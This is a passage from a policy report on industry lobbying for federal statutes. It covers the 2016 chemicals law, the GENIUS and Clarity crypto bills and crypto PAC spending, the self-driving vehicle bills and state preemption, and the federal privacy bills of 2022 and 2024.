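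That slowness is also why manufacturers have not gained much uniformity. They accepted a law that limits state rules on a chemical only after the EPA finishes its work on it, and in most cases the EPA has not. In 2023 Minnesota banned PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, from many consumer products, and the 2016 law did not block the ban because the EPA had not evaluated them. Wiley Rein's comparison criticizes the Senate draft for not addressing the growing number of state rules. A manufacturer that wants uniform rules should therefore want the EPA to have enough staff to finish its evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with lawsuits against the resulting rules.

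Congress has not changed the main terms of the statute in ten years, but the rules issued under it have been less durable. The methylene chloride rule lasted 28 months. The American Chemistry Council credits the current EPA with improving the program but fears that a later administration could reverse the changes. It therefore wants them written into the statute.

The threat of state regulation had not faded when the industry turned against the law. But its main complaint is about the rules for new chemicals, which states seldom regulate, so it would lose little protection from state rules by reopening that part of the deal. It lacks the votes in Congress to do so. Manufacturers accepted the duties in the 2016 law partly because a bill needed support from both parties, and the same requirement now protects those duties from repeal. Their gains since 2016 have come from the courts and the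 EPA.

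## Crypto: one requested law passed and a larger one blocked

Crypto firms and chemical manufacturers both have friendly regulators. Chemical manufacturers want to loosen an existing statute, but most of the crypto business has no statute of its own, and crypto firms fear that the next administration will treat them as the last one did.

### What crypto firms wanted

A company that sells securities to the public must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose its finances, unless an exemption applies. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, an investment counts as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the work of others. The SEC under President Biden concluded that most crypto tokens met this definition. In 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for operating without registration.

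Crypto firms replied that securities law, mostly written in the 1930s, did not fit them. Nobody can file annual reports for a network that no company runs. A registered stock exchange may list only registered securities, and almost no token was registered, so an exchange that followed the rules would have had very little to list.

The firms preferred the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which mainly oversees futures and other derivatives. It can punish fraud in direct sales of a commodity, but Congress has never let it license the exchanges where those sales happen. Moving oversight of tokens to the CFTC without a new statute would therefore leave crypto exchanges with no federal license.

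The lawsuits mostly ended without action by Congress. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. The agency's new chair, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry, according to NPR. PYMNTS describes the fight as having moved "from permission to permanence," and the firms now mainly want to keep what they have.

### The GENIUS Act

Congress began with stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Traders use them to move between other tokens, and people increasingly use them for payments. A stablecoin's value depends on the assets behind it. In March 2023 USDC, one of the two largest, fell to about 87 cents after its issuer, Circle, disclosed that $3.3 billion of the reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

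The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025, limits who may issue stablecoins for payments in the United States. According to Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025), an issuer must be a subsidiary of an insured bank, a federally approved nonbank, or a state-approved company. It must back every dollar of stablecoins with at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash, bank deposits and short-term Treasury bills. Each month it must publish what the reserves contain, and an accounting firm must examine the report. If the issuer goes bankrupt, the holders have first claim on the reserves.

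The Act also puts issuers with more than $10 billion outstanding under federal supervision and lets smaller ones choose a state regime that meets minimum federal standards, according to CryptoSlate's *Senate’s 68-30 cloture vote speeds GENIUS Act toward simple majority passage*. An issuer with federal approval no longer needs a separate license from each state, although general state consumer protection laws still apply to it.

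Earlier federal law had no reserve requirement for stablecoins. The Act adds one that is about as strict as the toughest state's rules. In 2022 New York told its issuers to back their coins fully, redeem them within two business days and have an accountant check the reserves every month. A large issuer that already followed those rules therefore gave up little by supporting the Act. It may also have gained an advantage over competitors, because foreign issuers can keep selling to Americans only if the Treasury finds their home country's rules comparable. That condition complicates business for Tether, Circle's larger rival, which is based in El Salvador.

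The bill passed with votes from both parties. In June 2025 it cleared the Senate's 60-vote hurdle by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, according to American Banker's *Senate stablecoin bill passes a key procedural vote*. The House passed it 308 to 122. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later compared it to the 1863 law that set up a national framework for bank-issued currency. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, voted against it, arguing that it did too little to protect consumers and the financial system and would let the president profit from his own stablecoin. The Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial, had launched one in March 2025.

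### Interest and rewards

The GENIUS Act forbids stablecoin issuers to pay interest to holders. Suppose an issuer has $10 billion in stablecoins outstanding and keeps the reserves in Treasury bills that pay 4%. It earns $400 million a year and the holders earn nothing. Without the ban, it could pay them 3% and still keep $100 million. Anyone whose checking account pays close to zero would then have a good reason to switch.

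Banks wanted the ban because they rely on those checking accounts. They asked the government to restrict a substitute for their product, much as Stigler's butter producers wanted it to suppress margarine. Crypto firms accepted the ban to get the rest of the law.

But the ban applies only to issuers. The issuer in the example could pay $300 million to a crypto exchange, which could pass it on to customers as "rewards" for holding the coin. Similarly, Circle shares the income from USDC's reserves with Coinbase, which pays rewards to customers who hold USDC. Banks say this makes the ban meaningless.

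The first big decision on rewards fell to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks and will supervise many stablecoin issuers. In February 2026 it proposed a 376-page rule with guidance on enforcing the ban and a $5 million minimum capital requirement for new issuers, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *OCC issues proposed rule on stablecoin regulation* (2026). The rule would also generally require issuers to redeem coins at face value within two business days, according to The Block's *OCC issues proposal to implement GENIUS Act, seeking public feedback*. The OCC asked the public 211 questions about the proposal, by the law firm Davis Polk's count (2026).

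Congress had told the agencies to finish their rules by July 2026, and they missed the deadline (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). The OCC issued its final rule on October 21. The rule left out the proposed limits on rewards from crypto platforms, and banks criticized the omission (EconoTimes, *OCC Rule Drops Proposed Limits on Stablecoin Rewards, Drawing ABA Criticism*, 2026). The exchanges won only in part, because the OCC will judge existing rewards programs individually (Radar Digital, *OCC finalizes GENIUS Act rules for stablecoins in the US*, 2026).

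The Act and the rule take effect on January 18, 2027, but the system will be incomplete. According to *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026), the OCC will issue the rules on money laundering and sanctions later, jointly with the Treasury, and had not yet said when it would start taking applications. The Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, had asked the OCC to postpone the reporting requirements until the core rules were complete and to coordinate with other regulators (ICBA's *Comptroller* (2026)).

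The same group cites research that stablecoins could cut community banks' lending by at least $850 billion, according to AiSeek's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rule After About 15 Months* (2026). Banks as a whole could lose much less lending. When someone moves $1,000 from a small bank into a stablecoin, the issuer buys a Treasury bill, and the seller deposits the $1,000 in a bank, often a large one.

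### What the Clarity Act would have done

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which covers the rest of the crypto market, would give most of the oversight to the CFTC and a smaller share to the SEC. The version that the House passed in July 2025, by 294 to 134, put the CFTC in charge of trading in "digital commodities", including the exchanges, brokers and dealers that handle it. Digital commodities are digital assets whose value relies on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns what. According to Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025), one way a token can qualify for exchange trading is by having a mature blockchain, which roughly means one that no person or group controls.

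Suppose a startup sells $20 million of tokens to fund a network. The buyers are counting on the startup's work, so the sale resembles an investment and the SEC would oversee it. Three years later, thousands of people run the network, and strangers trade the tokens on an exchange. The Clarity Act would put that trading under the CFTC. Under the SEC's theory during the Biden administration, the later trades could also be securities transactions, in which case the exchange would be breaking the law by not registering.

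Supporters say this gives customers a regulator they now lack. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," said Ryan VanGrack, Coinbase's vice chair, in NPR's report. Critics say the industry is choosing the weaker of two regulators and writing lenient rules into law, which industry executives deny. The CFTC is far smaller than the SEC, so moving oversight there could weaken enforcement even if the written rules were strict. Much would depend on whether Congress also gave the CFTC more money and staff.

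The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 gives both sides some support. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known backer of an earlier Senate bill to give the CFTC power over token trading. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing, and a jury later convicted him of fraud, so critics distrust his request for a regulator. But FTX also owned a small derivatives exchange, LedgerX, that the CFTC already supervised, and LedgerX still had its customers' money.

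### Why the Senate blocked it

The Senate Banking Committee approved its version of the bill 15 to 9, with two Democrats in favor. In the committee's announcement, its chairman, Tim Scott, said the bill set clear rules after nearly a year of bipartisan negotiation. Coin Insider's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Clarity Act 15-9 in Bipartisan Vote* noted that the bill still needed votes from at least seven Democrats on the Senate floor.

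On September 15, 2026, a Senate motion to end debate on taking up the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. According to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026), every Democrat who voted was opposed, along with two independents and four Republicans. The two Democrats who had supported the bill in committee had therefore changed sides. The four Republicans mattered less, because the motion would have been seven votes short even with their support.

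The most visible dispute was over officials' conflicts of interest. Democrats wanted a provision to stop officials from profiting from crypto, and the committee had sent the bill to the floor without settling the issue. According to AiSeek, whose articles are machine-written, Trump disclosed $1.4 billion in 2025 earnings from his family's crypto ventures. The provision would bind officials and cost Coinbase almost nothing, so the industry could not resolve the dispute with a concession of its own. It needed the president to accept a limit that might apply to his family's business.

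Senators also disagreed about customer protection. Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who chairs the Senate's digital assets subcommittee, said afterwards that Democrats had rejected rules on how exchanges must hold customers' money. But the Senate never voted on those rules separately, and a senator could have supported them but opposed the bill because other parts were too weak.

The third dispute, over stablecoin rewards, set banks against crypto firms. On the eve of the vote, PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026) reported that the remaining fights centered on crypto's involvement with banks. The Clarity Act gave the banks another chance to close the gap left by the GENIUS Act.

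Rewards had already split the crypto firms. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for the Banking Committee's draft, partly because of amendments that threatened its rewards, and the committee postponed its vote. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that no bill would be better than a bad one. Ripple, which is closely tied to the token XRP, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted the bill to proceed. The firms probably disagreed because an exchange earns a lot from stablecoins, while a company whose wealth is in tokens cares more about whether those tokens are legal. Coinbase supported the bill again by September. Its withdrawal is better evidence of what it wanted than years of general calls for regulation, because it was prepared to lose its preferred regulator over rewards.

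Eighteen Democrats had backed the GENIUS Act fifteen months earlier, but that law was narrower and included the ban on interest that banks wanted. The Clarity Act would have decided who regulates almost everything else in crypto, and the vote came seven weeks before midterm elections that Democrats had reason to think they would win. Blocking it gave them a chance to negotiate later with more seats, so their opposition does not show that they would have rejected the same bill in 2025.

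### What the industry spent on elections

Crypto companies and investors fund some of the largest super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The biggest network consists of Fairshake and two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats.

PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* (2026) used Federal Election Commission filings to add up the industry's spending on the 2026 elections through November 11.

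| Committee | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Defend American Jobs | $105.0m | 62% |
| Protect Progress | $30.3m | 18% |
| Fairshake | $19.4m | 12% |
| Digital Freedom Fund | $9.0m | 5% |
| Fellowship PAC | $4.5m | 3% |
| Total | $168.1m | 100% |

About two-thirds of this supported candidates and the rest opposed them. Reuters estimated a similar total of $176 million across more than 100 races, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Estimates $176 Million in U.S. Crypto Midterm Spending* (2026). Fairshake's filings show $169.5 million paid out by October 14, but $139 million of that went to its affiliates, so adding it to the affiliates' spending would count the same money twice.

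Crypto PACs got poor results for the money they spent. Basis Desk's *Crypto PACs Win 28 of 30 House Races but Stumble in Senate* (2026) counted 28 winners in the first 30 House races called, but only one in four Senate races. Of the $89.5 million spent on those races, $21.9 million, less than a quarter, went to the winning side. The House record is weak evidence of influence, since a committee can win often by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

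Most of the losses came from Ohio, where the committees spent more than $40 million supporting the Republican senator Jon Husted and another $24 million opposing his Democratic challenger, Sherrod Brown, who won. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, also reports that Bryan Steil, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost in Wisconsin. The industry did better in Nebraska, where it spent over $13 million to help Senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee.

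In 2024 the same network spent about $40 million to defeat Brown, who then chaired that committee. Seven months after he lost, 18 Democrats voted for the GENIUS Act, and some of them may have feared the same treatment. But in September 2026 the network had an even larger fund, roughly $260 million, and no Democrat voted to take up the Clarity Act. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans in this cycle, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, which gave the party little reason to help. Under Stigler's theory, concentrated money should beat scattered voters. Here the industry also faced the banks, which are just as concentrated, and the president's earnings gave voters an objection they could understand without studying token markets.

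### Agency rules in place of a statute

The SEC had started writing its own rules before the vote. On August 18 it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would exempt certain token sales from registration. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), one exemption would cover startups raising up to $5 million over four years, and another offerings of up to $75 million. Alois's *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) reported that the proposal would also preempt state authority over these offerings. Euronews' *SEC unveils new crypto rules hailed as win for digital asset industry* (2026) reported a warm reception.

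Two days after the Senate vote, the SEC gave some crypto projects a five-year exemption from registering as exchanges or dealers when they support trading in tokens that represent company shares (Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*). The SEC can therefore give the industry much of what it wanted without Congress, but not CFTC licenses for token exchanges.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | How a later government could undo it |
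|---|---|---|
| GENIUS Act | In force from January 2027 | A new statute |
| OCC stablecoin rule | Final, in force from January 2027 | A new rule, after public comment |
| Regulation Crypto Assets | Proposed in August | The SEC could drop it, or replace it once final |
| Tokenized stock exemption | Issued in September for five years | The SEC could end it early or let it lapse |
| Clarity Act | Blocked in the Senate | Nothing to undo |

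Suppose a firm can spend $30 million on a trading venue that relies on the five-year exemption and earns $10 million a year. If the exemption lasts, the firm makes $20 million. If a new administration ends it after two years, the firm loses $10 million. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected profit is $5 million, so the firm would accept up to $15 million in extra compliance costs for a statute that guaranteed all five years. Fear of the next administration can thus lead firms to accept tougher duties than they face today, as fear of strict states does in Vogel's account.

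The crypto firms have less time to make that trade than they had hoped. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats by the 14th and a few races undecided, and Warren is likely to chair the Banking Committee (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *8 Questions I'm Watching Right Now*). According to the newsletter, the Clarity Act is finished in its current form. In mid-November, Lummis was still arguing that the bill closed a loophole for tokens that Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). A report by DefiLlama Research and the crypto exchange Bybit called passage before January 3 possible but unlikely, and confirming regulators or passing narrower crypto tax changes more achievable (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*).

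House Democrats are drafting a replacement that would make the SEC the main regulator and limit officials' crypto holdings (Basis Desk, *House Democrats Draft New Crypto Market Structure Bill*, 2026). The industry wanted a statute to protect it from the SEC, but this bill would write the SEC's authority over it into law. Democrats will be about five votes short of 60 in the Senate, however, and Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Republicans would need about 15 Democratic votes to pass anything like the Clarity Act.

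The GENIUS Act looks much safer. Patrick McHenry, a Republican and former chair of the House Financial Services Committee, does not expect the new House to pass anti-crypto bills, according to Basis Desk's *McHenry* (2026). Banks will probably keep fighting over rewards, since the next Comptroller of the Currency could restore the limits the OCC dropped without needing a vote in Congress.

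## Self-driving cars: nearly a decade of requests for a federal law

Self-driving car developers were asking Congress for a federal law by 2017, and they still do not have one. As with crypto, a friendly agency has given them more than Congress has. But they also depend on the states, which decide who may drive on public roads.

### Who regulates a car with no driver

Federal law governs how a vehicle is built. Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can test them later and order a recall. Once an NHTSA standard is in effect, no state can set a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, and California has no exemption like the one it has for emissions. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic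 laws.

In a driverless car, the driver is software that the manufacturer installs. A state that requires a permit for that software is licensing a driver, as states always have, but it is also judging how a vehicle performs, which is normally a federal job. Federal law has left the states' rules in place because no federal standard covers how well the software drives.

Several federal equipment standards assume a human driver, for example by requiring a brake pedal. A company that wants to sell cars without a brake pedal needs an exemption, which can cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

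### The bills of 2017 to 2021

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September 2017. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of self-driving vehicles unless their rules matched the federal ones. It would also have raised the cap on exemptions in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year.

A similar Senate bill, the AV START Act, cleared the commerce committee a month later. Several Democratic senators then held it up because they wanted stronger safety requirements, and trial lawyers objected that companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. In 2018 the sponsors tried and failed to attach it to larger bills. The House and Senate bills both left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union wanted.

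Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, tried again in 2020 and 2021 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The House took no action on the 2021 bill, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (*Review*, 2026). In January 2026 the two released a new draft, which Latta introduced in February as the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

### How the 2026 bill would work

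A manufacturer would have to compile a safety case before selling a self-driving vehicle. A safety case is a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system will not pose an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. In it, the manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the system is designed for, and how the company decided that the system performed well enough. It would also have to explain how the system detects pedestrians and school buses, follows traffic law, is protected against hacking, and stops safely when it cannot continue.

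The bill calls for an argument partly because road tests alone can't settle whether the cars are safe. Crashes kill about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A company whose cars had never killed anyone would still need to drive them about 250 million miles to be 95% confident that their death rate was no higher than that. (The rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the rate.) Each large software update would also make the earlier miles less informative.

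NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to issue a standard requiring safety cases. The agency would not approve them in advance, and companies would hand them over only on request. Sidley sees a legal problem because federal vehicle standards must be objective and the bill uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient." If the agency found a safety case inadequate, the company could reasonably disagree about what those words mean.

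The bill would also bar NHTSA from requiring manual controls in a fully driverless passenger car, as long as an occupant could make it stop safely and get out. Companies could carry paying passengers while testing vehicles that do not meet all federal standards, if the agency agreed. A separate draft from Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would have raised the exemption cap to 90,000 vehicles.

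Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems, and the current version generally allows five days for the most serious ones. The bill would replace the order with a national database and allow 30 days. It would also require companies to report their mileage every quarter for five years. Outsiders need that mileage to calculate crash rates.

### What the preemption clause would displace

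Under the bill, states and cities could not prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale of a self-driving vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. They also could not require their own reports on crashes that the federal database covers. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion and insurance, and injured people could still sue.

Sidley expects the clause to "slice that patchwork to tatters" but also points out a gap. The clause protects making, selling and importing vehicles, so states might still regulate vehicles already in use. A state might still be able to do what California did in October 2023, when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It is even less clear whether a state could require a licensed person behind the wheel of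 every car, because a developer would call that a partial ban on sales and a state would call it a traffic law. Courts would have to decide, so developers might get much less uniformity than they expect.

The timing is worse for the states, which would lose their power once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, whether or not NHTSA had read it or written its standard. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline, it would have to explain why in a report to Congress, but the states would not regain their power. Under the 2016 chemicals law, by contrast, a state can act again when the EPA misses the deadline for an evaluation.

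The bill is stronger than current federal law, which has no standard for how well a car drives itself, but weaker than California's permit system, which lets the state keep a company's cars off the road. Compliance would probably cost established developers little, since safety cases are already common in the industry, according to Sidley.

### The subcommittee vote

On February 10, 2026, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11. Dingell withdrew as a sponsor and joined the other Democrats in voting no. Smart Cities Dive attributes the opposition to preemption and to data reporting requirements that some members found too weak. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), Dingell asked for certainty for carmakers and strong oversight, but did not say why she had changed her mind. She said she still expected a bipartisan law.

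The full committee later approved a companion bill on vehicle safety by 48 to 1, according to CongressDocket. That bill had no major self-driving provisions. The SELF DRIVE Act has not advanced past the subcommittee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

### The case for the bill

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, says developers need clear rules to expand nationwide. Honda also wants a single national standard, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) argues that the bill would prevent a patchwork of regulations and make the Department of Transportation finish important rules.

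Supporters also make a safety argument. Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said human error causes most crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, keeping them out of a state leads to avoidable deaths. This is a strong reason to let safe systems onto the road quickly, but it supports preemption only if the federal check reliably separates safe systems from unsafe ones.

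### The case against it

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told the subcommittee that the bill did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the bill's broad claim of federal authority. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the bill "deeply flawed legislation," and the National Governors Association worried that states would lose authority. Unions resisted the bill, and in 2026 jobs were also an issue in local fights over robotaxis.

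Cities have complained more about cars that block streets. During a power outage in San Francisco, some Waymo cars stopped and held up traffic. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, asked for more data on such stoppages and how they affect emergency crews. The self-driving bill's database would cover only crashes, but its preemption clause would leave states free to require reports on stoppages.

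In July, San Francisco took its complaints to Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). State agencies issue robotaxi permits in California, so the city has little power of its own to defend. A congressman also proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Some of the developers' critics therefore want a federal law too, as long as it adds duties for developers.

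### Driverless trucks

Rules for driverless trucks got much further in Congress. On May 22, 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion road and transit bill. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the bill's rules for self-driving commercial vehicles, which cover trucks and other vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, large passenger vehicles, and any vehicle that carries hazardous materials, but not most robotaxis.

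| | SELF DRIVE Act | Truck provisions of the BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case must show | No unreasonable risk | At least as safe as a human driver |
| State law | Blocks bans on selling vehicles that have a safety case | Federal officials can override state rules one at a time |
| Person on board | Not required in fully driverless cars | Required for school buses and hazardous loads |
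| Committee vote | 12 to 11 (subcommittee) | 62 to 2 (full committee) |

The truck provisions also contain concessions to unions and people injured in crashes. Remote drivers would need commercial licenses and would have to work in the United States under the usual limits on driving hours. The bill would pay for retraining drivers, and union representatives would sit on the committee that advises on later rules. The manufacturer of a fully driverless truck would normally take on a human driver's legal duties, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

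The truck provisions would do little to fix the "confusing patchwork" of state rules that Vince Fong, the California Republican who wrote them, says they would address (Office of Congressman Vince Fong, 2026). Federal officials can already override a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would only clarify that this power extends to driverless trucks. Sidley notes that officials have rarely used it. Courts upheld the best-known use, against California's meal and rest break rules for truckers, partly because judges then deferred to agencies' readings of statutes, which they no longer do.

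A narrower change in the bill would help truck developers. Federal rules require someone to put warning devices on the road when a truck stops on a highway, which is difficult with nobody on board. The bill would allow flashing beacons on the cab instead.

The full House never voted on the bill. In early November, Davis (2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*) counted fewer than 20 working days left for it. Congress has extended the existing transportation law only until December 11 (Wilson 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Democrats take over the House in January, and Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said it will not start "from scratch." Transit and safety advocates want the committee to start over and object, among other things, that the bill would speed up the rollout of untested vehicles (Wilson 2026, *Petitions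 Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). The truck provisions will need a new bill, but they have a better chance of being included in one than the SELF DRIVE Act does.

### What governs self-driving cars now

More than 30 states have laws on self-driving vehicles. Some require testing or permits, some allow only pilot programs, and others require a person behind the wheel. States are still writing rules for driverless trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing to regular service.

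NHTSA has begun to remove the requirements that assume a driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. It may change the mirror requirement next. These changes would help Tesla, which plans to sell its Cybercab without traditional controls. The 2,500 cap would also matter less, since a car that meets the rewritten standards needs no exemption.

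The agency is also planning the first federal standards for how self-driving cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests, so that manufacturers know for certain whether a car passes, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The plan followed a series of failures. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In September the department made the new standards part of a national strategy that also promises developers "regulatory certainty" (the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*).

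### Why there is still no law

One explanation is that each bill fails because of the demand for preemption. The 2026 committee votes support this: the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override many state laws, passed by one vote, while a bill that would override few passed by 60. But the second bill also included $580 billion for roads and transit, and its truck provisions made concessions on jobs and liability that the SELF DRIVE Act lacked. The 2017 House bill also weakens this explanation, because it had a broad preemption clause and passed by voice vote. Preemption has probably become harder to pass since then, as states now have more rules that a federal law could override and voters have seen the cars go wrong.

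In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes. That explanation fits the 2018 dispute over arbitration better than the 2026 bill, under which companies that comply can still be sued.

Another explanation is that developers can expand well enough without a federal law. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to serve 40 cities, 28 of them in states that allow driverless service, and can launch in five a year. Those 28 cities would take it more than five years. Until then, a federal law would mostly change which cities come first, though it would matter more to the company if the most profitable cities were in the other states.

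A single state that doesn't allow driverless trucks can block an entire interstate route. If seven in ten states allowed them, and those states were scattered at random, only about a quarter of four-state routes would be open from end to end (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The real share would be higher because neighboring states tend to have similar laws. Truck developers should still want a national rule more than robotaxi companies do, but the truck provisions would override less state law.

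Waymo already sells rides in several states, including Arizona, California and Texas, so this explanation is plausible. But it is incomplete, because the industry keeps lobbying for the bill and some large markets remain closed. On November 12, 2026, a D.C. Council committee killed a bill to allow driverless taxis in Washington (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Opponents had raised concerns about job losses and public safety (Collins 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

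The two explanations work better together. Each side finds the current arrangement easier to accept than the other's bill. A developer that can keep expanding for years in cities already open to it can reject a bill that adds duties and leaves state bans in place. Opponents can reject a bill that overrides the states because they already have state laws and federal crash reports.

NHTSA could change this balance without Congress. Under the 1966 statute, a final federal standard on how self-driving cars behave would override any state standard that differs on the same point, so developers could get part of the preemption they want from an agency rule. States would probably argue in court that their permits regulate drivers, not vehicles.

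## Consumer privacy: no federal statute, and state laws shaped by industry

Large technology companies have also spent most of a decade asking Congress for a privacy law, which it has not passed. Without a federal law, self-driving car developers expanded in states that already welcomed them, whereas the technology companies helped write state privacy laws.

The United States has no general privacy statute, only federal laws that each cover one kind of data or business. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, binds doctors and insurers but not most fitness apps. In June 2018 California passed the first broad state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people see the data a company holds about them, delete it and stop its sale. Campaigners had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot but withdrew it when the legislature acted.

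### What the companies asked for

Three months later, executives from Amazon, Apple, AT&T, Charter, Google and Twitter told the Senate commerce committee that they supported a federal privacy law. In September 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, sent congressional leaders a similar request signed by 51 of its members, including the heads of Amazon and IBM. Its proposal would have given consumers rights over their data in every state, but also overridden state privacy laws and given people no right to sue.

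Both conditions reduce legal risk. *A Risk-Based Theory of Regulation and Regulatory Capture* (2024), published by AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that companies like Meta and Google prefer a federal law mainly because each state law adds compliance costs and more litigation. Under California's law, people can sue only over data breaches that result from poor security, but they can claim $100 to $750 each without proving a loss, according to Johnson. A breach that exposed a million Californians could therefore cost a company $100 million to $750 million.

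### The federal bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have overridden most state privacy laws, but it also contained much that the companies disliked. It limited the data they could collect, banned discriminatory uses and gave people a limited right to sue. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, with two California Democrats opposed. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and the bill never reached the House floor. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

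That bill tested whether businesses wanted uniform rules enough to accept strict duties in exchange. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's right to sue. Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, in *Laboratories of Capture*, a critical study of tech lobbying for the advocacy group Issue One, say industry lobbying worsened the disputes that sank this bill and the next one.

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, wrote the next federal privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), by EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, two advocacy groups that want strict privacy laws, attributes the bill's failure to disagreement over its anti-discrimination provisions. The sponsors removed those provisions in June and lost the support of civil rights groups. House Republican leaders still opposed the right to sue, and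 the committee canceled its vote.

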